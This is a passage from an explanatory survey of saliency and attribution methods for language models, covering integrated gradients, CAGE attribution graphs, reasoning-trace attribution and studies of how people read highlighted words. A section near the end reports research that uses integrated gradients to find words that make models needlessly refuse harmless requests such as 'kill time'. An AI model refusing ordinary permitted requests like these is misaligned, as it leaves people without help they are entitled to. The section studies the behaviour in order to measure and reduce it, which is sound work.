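OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many feedforward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. Gradients miss these jumps, so if a logit rises smoothly by 6 along the path and jumps by another 4 at a switch, the scores add up to 6 instead of 10, no matter how many integration steps the user chooses.

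Nguyen measured the completeness gap as a percentage of the actual change in the logit. When the router made new choices at every step, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the router kept its choices from the real text, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. At 200 steps, fixing the choices reduced the gap for 57 of 60 questions.

Fixing the router's choices means the scores explain a slightly different model, one that processes even the zero baseline with experts chosen for real text. The calculation was also still inaccurate at 200 steps, with a 17% gap remaining. On a diffusion language model, more steps generally reduced the gap, which was 13% at 2,048 steps. That model differs from OLMoE in many ways besides routing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

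Although the scores failed the completeness check, their rankings beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). These tests depend only on the order of the scores, which may be enough for finding a few influential tokens, but measuring how much of the logit came from the question also requires completeness.

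Nguyen adds that a deletion test should alter only the eligible tokens and then measure the probability of the original response. Letting the model write a new response would test something else.

### How CAGE follows influence through generated text

Scoring the prompt directly misses the indirect routes, such as the one from "dog" through "chien" to "noir". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE to include them. It works with any saliency method that can score one prediction at a time:

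1. For each generated token, score all the earlier tokens, including the generated ones.
2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that each generated token has shares of influence that add up to 1.
3. Start with the first generated token, whose influence comes entirely from the prompt.
4. For each later token, add the direct share of every prompt token to the shares that reach it through earlier generated tokens.
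5. If the output to explain has several tokens, add up their results.

If $A_{t,i}$ is the direct share of token $i$ in the prediction of token $t$, the total influence of prompt token $p$ is

$$T_{t,p} = A_{t,p} + \sum_{i} A_{t,i}\,T_{i,p}$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens generated before $t$. In their experiments, Walker and Ewetz applied this to whole sentences to save computation.

Suppose a prompt says that Tom has 3 boxes, that each box holds 4 apples, and that he eats 2. The model writes "That makes 12 apples" and then "So 10 are left". The direct shares below are invented:

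| Sentence to explain | 3 boxes | 4 apples each | Eats 2 | "That makes 12 apples" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That makes 12 apples" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| "So 10 are left", direct | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "So 10 are left", total from the prompt | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 | – |

Direct scores would suggest that the answer depended only on the two apples Tom ate. CAGE passes the 0.7 back to the sentences about the boxes, giving each 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

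The calculation assumes that influence passes on proportionally. This is reasonable if the last sentence used the number 12, but if it mainly copied the style of the previous sentence, CAGE would still credit the sentences about the boxes. Discarding negative scores also hides text that counted against the output, and making every row add up to 1 hides how much a prediction depended on the context. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's computation. In their tests, relaxing the rules about signs and sums made the results substantially worse.

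### What the CAGE results show

They compared CAGE with direct scores on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five saliency methods. The main test measured the area under a deletion curve for whole prompt sentences, where lower is better. These are the results for two of the methods on the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Dataset and model | IG, direct | IG, CAGE | Single deletions, direct | Single deletions, CAGE |
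|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA, Llama | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| MorehopQA, Qwen | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Facts, Llama | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.227 |
| Facts, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

MorehopQA questions take several steps to answer, and in Facts the model has to repeat some of the facts in a list. CAGE improved all 80 results that Walker and Ewetz highlight, by an average of 11% on these two datasets and 16% on mathematics. The averages cover all five methods and two versions of the deletion measure.

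The gains for integrated gradients were smaller, at 3–13% in this table. Even with CAGE, integrated gradients did worse in most rows than single deletions, which score each sentence by removing it alone. The test favors single deletions because it also removes sentences, but the choice of saliency method mattered at least as much as the graph.

A better ranking of the prompt sentences doesn't show that the influence followed the routes in the graph, because graphs with different routes could produce the same ranking. To check a route, one would have to change the sentence in the middle of it, for example by replacing 12 with 15, and see whether the answer changes to 13.

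A second test used mathematics problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The score was based on how many of the needed sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this score by 40% on average, but with integrated gradients the score fell slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models, from 0.160 to 0.151 on Llama and from 0.582 to 0.580 on Qwen. The score also depends on the assumption that each needed sentence deserves similar credit, which is a judgement about the problem and may not be true of the model.

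### Long reasoning traces

Indirect routes from the input to the answer matter more in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studies models that reason about images and reports that the final answer's scores fall mostly on the intermediate reasoning, with little on the visual evidence behind it. The paper attributes this to methods that follow only direct routes or a limited number of steps, and proposes adding up all the routes.

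Other researchers score the reasoning steps themselves. One simple method adds the steps one at a time, makes the model answer after each, and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) argues that this undervalues steps such as restating the problem or exploring a wrong approach, which may help only later. It therefore uses integrated gradients to score each segment's effect on the final answer.

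*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) found that sentences in which a model plans or backtracks often have an unusually large influence on later reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how each step's log-probability depends on the steps before it. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, the first and last steps stood out, and models appeared to refer back to the prompt in the middle and later stages. If so, a prompt sentence can affect the answer both directly and through the reasoning.

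Another way to include the reasoning is to make it part of the target. In the apples example, the sentence about the boxes makes "That makes 12 apples" more likely, so it gets credit for the whole response even if it has no direct effect on the last sentence. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) does this by replacing chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text token and measuring the change in the log-probability of the original reasoning and answer.

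DeltaTrace then divides that change among the tokens in one backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at the actual input, but DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the masked and original values at each operation. When two values are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally. It would give 1 on the earlier saturation example and 3 and 3 on the interaction example, the same as integrated gradients. It needs no intermediate steps, and the scores add up to the measured change.

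On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test where lower is better. FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses, was the closest competitor on these three:

| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH, mathematical problems | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
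| MoreHopQA, questions with several steps | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

The comparison did not include integrated gradients or gradient × input. DeltaTrace also starts from the effect of masking, which suits it to a deletion test.

A saliency score for the whole response counts everything a prompt token made more likely, including the phrasing. A user who cares only about the answer can compute the score for just the answer's tokens, but this holds the reasoning fixed, so the score omits any effect the prompt token had on the answer through the reasoning.

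### Context that repeats what the model already knows

Even a score for the right target can be hard to interpret if the model could have answered without the context. Suppose a prompt contains a passage that supports the answer, but the model also learned that fact in training. Removing the passage barely changes the prediction, so the passage gets a low score, just as an irrelevant one would.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question came with three passages from documents they used to fine-tune a model and three from documents they held back. They tested four methods, based mainly on removing text or on Shapley values, on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

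Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. The methods were also adapted to guess whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after fine-tuning. That objection is fair if the score is meant to identify supporting evidence, but a score meant to show how much the model depends on the passage should fall when the model no longer needs it. The near-random guesses are more worrying for users, because they mean that a low score doesn't indicate its cause.

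The study did not test integrated gradients, but the method's completeness property leads to the same difficulty. If only the passage changes along the path from the baseline to the input, its token scores must add up to the effect of replacing the passage with its baseline. When the model can produce the fact without the passage, that total may be close to zero, although individual tokens can still have large scores that cancel out.

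A similar ambiguity arises when another part of the prompt contains the same information. Shilpika and colleagues address this by also measuring how uncertain the model is about a prompt token, given the rest of the text. A token with a near-zero score was redundant if the model could easily have predicted it, and made no difference to the response if the model could not. The simplest way to check whether the answer could have come from the model's weights is to ask the question without the passage.

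### Which question each score answers

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| One token, with all earlier tokens eligible | What in the context, including the model's own words, helped predict this token? |
| One token compared with a foil | What favoured this token over that alternative? |
| One token, with only the prompt eligible | Which parts of the prompt mattered, given what the model had already written? |
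| The whole response, with only the prompt eligible | Which parts of the prompt made this exact response more likely? |
| CAGE | Which parts of the prompt influenced the output, directly or through generated text, if influence passes on in proportion? |

These scores all concern a response that already exists. They don't show what the model would have written for a different prompt, which could have led to different reasoning from the first sentence on. To find that out, the user has to edit the prompt and generate a new response, or several if the model samples its words at random.

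## How people read and use saliency scores

A saliency score helps only if people read it correctly. Readers usually want a reason for the model's prediction, and they can easily infer one that the scores do not contain.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives a fact-checking example in which the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A reader could conclude that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. Separate token scores can't show such a link, and they could be the same if the model used each name independently. The thesis therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

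Some systems make this kind of inference for the reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a language model to turn the top-scoring words and sentences into one fluent sentence. Its instructions suggest the wording "The model appears to rely on..." and forbid any mention of scores. This sentence is easier to read than a heatmap, but it presents a ranking of the input text as a claim about what the model relies on.

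### How readers misjudge coloured words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the displayed scores correctly. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews, with a shade of red behind each word to represent its saliency score. In each review, participants rated one word from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to a model that judges sentiment. The saliency scores were random, so participants could infer them only from the colour.

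Two further experiments used German sentences with a fact-checking task (25 people) and English reviews with real integrated gradients scores (60 people). Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings in the first experiment, but other features also had statistically significant effects:

| Feature | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
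| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| How far into the experiment the sentence came | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Capital letters, grammatical role, position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise was probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly reported what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why it would be important. A model may well rely on punctuation, so a reader like this could dismiss a correct score.

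The analysis measures these effects on a continuous scale that underlies the seven ratings, so their size is hard to express in rating points. Writing a German word entirely in capitals raised its perceived importance by 1.91 on this scale compared with lower case, and capitalising the first letter raised it by 0.41. Word length influenced perceived importance in all three experiments. Some scepticism about the colours was reasonable because two of the experiments used random ones, but this can't justify the influence of word length.

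Schuff and colleagues also tried two corrections. Bar charts, which give every word the same drawing area, removed the effect of word length. The other correction used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words' colours. This stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. Most other effects remained under both corrections.

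The colour of one word can also change how important its neighbour seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same rating task on 150 Wikipedia sentences, showing random scores to 64 people and SHAP scores to 36. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase. Unrelated neighbours made a word seem less important by contrast.

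The general finding was more stable than the details, which depended on the type of score. Words on the left had significant effects with random scores but not with SHAP scores, while words on the right in the same phrase mattered only with SHAP scores. The study supports the claim that neighbouring colours can distort how people read a word's score, but it doesn't provide a rule for correcting the distortion.

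### Predicting and changing a model's output

A person who reads the scores correctly may still not understand the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The students studied examples of a model's predictions, predicted its output on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted again. In another test, the students predicted how edits to an input would change the output. The model was wrong on enough of the inputs that students could not do well just by guessing the correct label.

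For film reviews, LIME raised students' accuracy in predicting the model's output by 1.0 percentage point, from an average of 62.7%. The margin of error was 9.6 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. On tabular data about people's incomes, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points. Students' opinions of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate the effect of edits.

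Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let people experiment with the model. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people find very hard. Participants guessed the model's prediction for a review, then had three minutes to flip it by editing the text without changing the opinion of the hotel. The prediction and the highlights updated as they edited. After every two reviews with highlights, they did one without. For a BERT classifier, the results were:

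| Explanation | Model's output guessed correctly | Flipped with highlights visible | Flipped without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights of a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights plus lists of typical words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

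The control group never saw highlights, but its two flip rates come from the same two sets of reviews. Integrated gradients helped people change a prediction while they could see the scores, but the advantage almost disappeared on reviews without highlights. It did not help them guess the model's output. They guessed before seeing the highlights for each review, so a correct guess depended on what they had learned from earlier reviews.

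Participants edited words highlighted by LIME at least as readily as those highlighted by integrated gradients, but with LIME they flipped no more predictions than the control group. The gain from integrated gradients therefore probably came from which words it highlighted, not from highlighting alone.

The most helpful aid was a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class, taken from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. People could reuse those words on any review, whereas a saliency score describes one prediction. Yin and Neubig's students, who saw scores for the prediction they were guessing, gained only a few percentage points.

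### When highlights make advice more persuasive

A decision-maker may care less about predicting the model than about getting the right answer. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked groups of 80 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from a linear classifier:

| Help | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Classifier's prediction | 61.9% |
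| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap improved participants' accuracy, but apparently by making them follow the classifier more often. Participants who saw it agreed with 78.7% of the predictions. Someone who agreed with a randomly chosen 78.7% of an 87% accurate classifier's predictions would be right about 71% of the time, almost as often as these participants were. Participants who saw randomly highlighted words agreed with 73.4% of the predictions.

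*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the data and estimated that heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with showing the prediction alone. Random heatmaps raised it by 7 points. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from persuading people to accept the classifier's predictions, which would be harmful if the classifier were less accurate than the people using it.

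Their reanalysis of another study, in which people judged the sentiment of product reviews, found changes of −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues explain that highlights add no information for an ideal reasoner who has the text and already knows how texts relate to correct answers. Highlights can only help people notice what they would otherwise miss, and people judging sentiment miss little. This argument is weaker for debugging, because a developer looking for a fault does not yet know how the model behaves.

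People may also fail to notice when someone has tampered with an explanation. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered the output of a gradient-based method for text classifiers. They found in an experiment with 200 participants that the altered explanations could fool people.

Evidence from current language models is sparser and less direct. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people used a language model's answers to make decisions. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the model more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. The marks showed uncertainty rather than saliency, but the result raises the same concern that detailed marking can make an answer more persuasive.

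### Debugging prompts

Developers can edit the prompt and run the model again instead of relying on the highlights alone. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this, built on Google's Learning Interpretability Tool. It computes gradient norms or gradient × input and adds up the token scores within each word, sentence or paragraph.

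In one example, a prompt asks a Gemma model to recommend restaurant dishes and includes three worked examples. For a customer who can't eat eggs, the model notes that a quiche contains eggs but still calls it worth trying. The heatmap for this recommendation highlights a sentence in a worked example about onion soup. That sentence correctly says that the customer dislikes onions, but the next line tells the customer to try the soup anyway. The developer corrects this line and reruns the prompt to check the fix.

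The developer used the score to find the right part of the prompt and found the error by reading that part, although the highlighted sentence was not itself the error.

After editing a prompt, developers need to rerun the model and check its answer, because the heatmap alone can wrongly suggest that the edit worked. In another example, a model set up a mathematics problem with the right numbers but calculated the wrong answer, and the heatmap was spread evenly over earlier answers in the prompt. After the developer removed some calculation notes, the heatmap concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong.

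Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most saliency methods do not causally predict a model's behaviour, and they present the scores as a guide to what is likely to matter. They warn that adding up scores can make long passages look more important, although they saw no major problem in informal checks. They give examples of how to use their tool but don't measure whether it makes debugging faster or more successful.

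Other tools combine scores with changes to the input. *PromptExp* (2024) offers integrated gradients and token masking for explaining prompts, and masking did best in its case studies. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) shows integrated gradients heatmaps for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model alongside the effects of edits. In one example, it removes a sentence in which the user takes a side before asking for the model's opinion, and tracks how the likelihoods of later tokens change.

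### Finding words that trigger needless refusals

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill time" on a flight. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, used integrated gradients to look for the words responsible in 25 models:

1. Record which of 30,000 prompts the target model refuses.
2. Train a small DeBERTa classifier to predict those refusals.
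3. Apply integrated gradients to the classifier and divide each token's score by how often the token occurs in English.
4. Ask GPT-4o-mini to write harmless new prompts containing the top three tokens.
5. Keep the prompts that the classifier expects the target to refuse, then test them on the target itself.

The division in step 3 favours rare words. A common word with a score of 0.5 and a frequency of 5% gets an adjusted score of 10, while a word with a score of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.01% gets 2,000. This helps remove words like "the", but the adjusted scores no longer add up to the change in the target. The division may also favour odd fragments. The triggers Pu and colleagues found for Qwen and Gemma models included "ians", which is hard to understand, as well as the clearer "sneak".

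The scores explain the small classifier, which might predict a refusal for different reasons than the target model has for refusing. Using a separate classifier also lets the method work on models whose weights are private, such as GPT-4o-mini. The process produced 450,000 prompts. In tests on the target models, Gemma models refused the most and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused the least.

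Testing the prompts on the target checks whether the process finds needless refusals. It is a weaker check on individual words, because a new prompt differs from the old one in many other ways. To test whether "sneak" causes a refusal, one could replace it with a neutral word and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Scores as hypotheses and as final accounts

The best argument for using saliency to generate hypotheses is that it narrows the search. A 1,000-token prompt has 1,000 possible single-token deletions and almost 500,000 possible pairs. Gradient × input can rank all the tokens with one gradient computation, and the developer can then test a few edits. A misleading score usually just wastes a run. Integrated gradients produced a gain in Arora and colleagues' experiment under these conditions, with people seeing the effect of each edit immediately.

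As with deletion tests, a successful edit doesn't prove that the score was faithful. A developer who edits only high-scoring words can also miss a cause that received a low score, so testing some low-scoring words is worthwhile too. A developer who already has a specific question can instead query the model repeatedly without using scores.

Treating saliency scores as a final explanation is easiest to justify for a linear model. Lai and Tan's classifier adds up a contribution from each word, so the full list of contributions explains the whole decision, and there is no need to rerun the model on an edited text. Integrated gradients extends this idea to neural networks through completeness, which means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. An auditor could reproduce the calculation and keep it as a record of that prediction,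 whereas a rerun would show how the model handles a different text.

But even an exact account may not give people a working understanding of the model. Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier, and participants who saw its true weights guessed its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no explanation. For a neural network, the account also depends on the target, the baseline and the path, which the coloured words don't show. Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who sees an explanation of a prediction about reoffending, might be unable to change the defendant's details and rerun the model, and the highlights would not show whether the judge had inferred the wrong reason from them.
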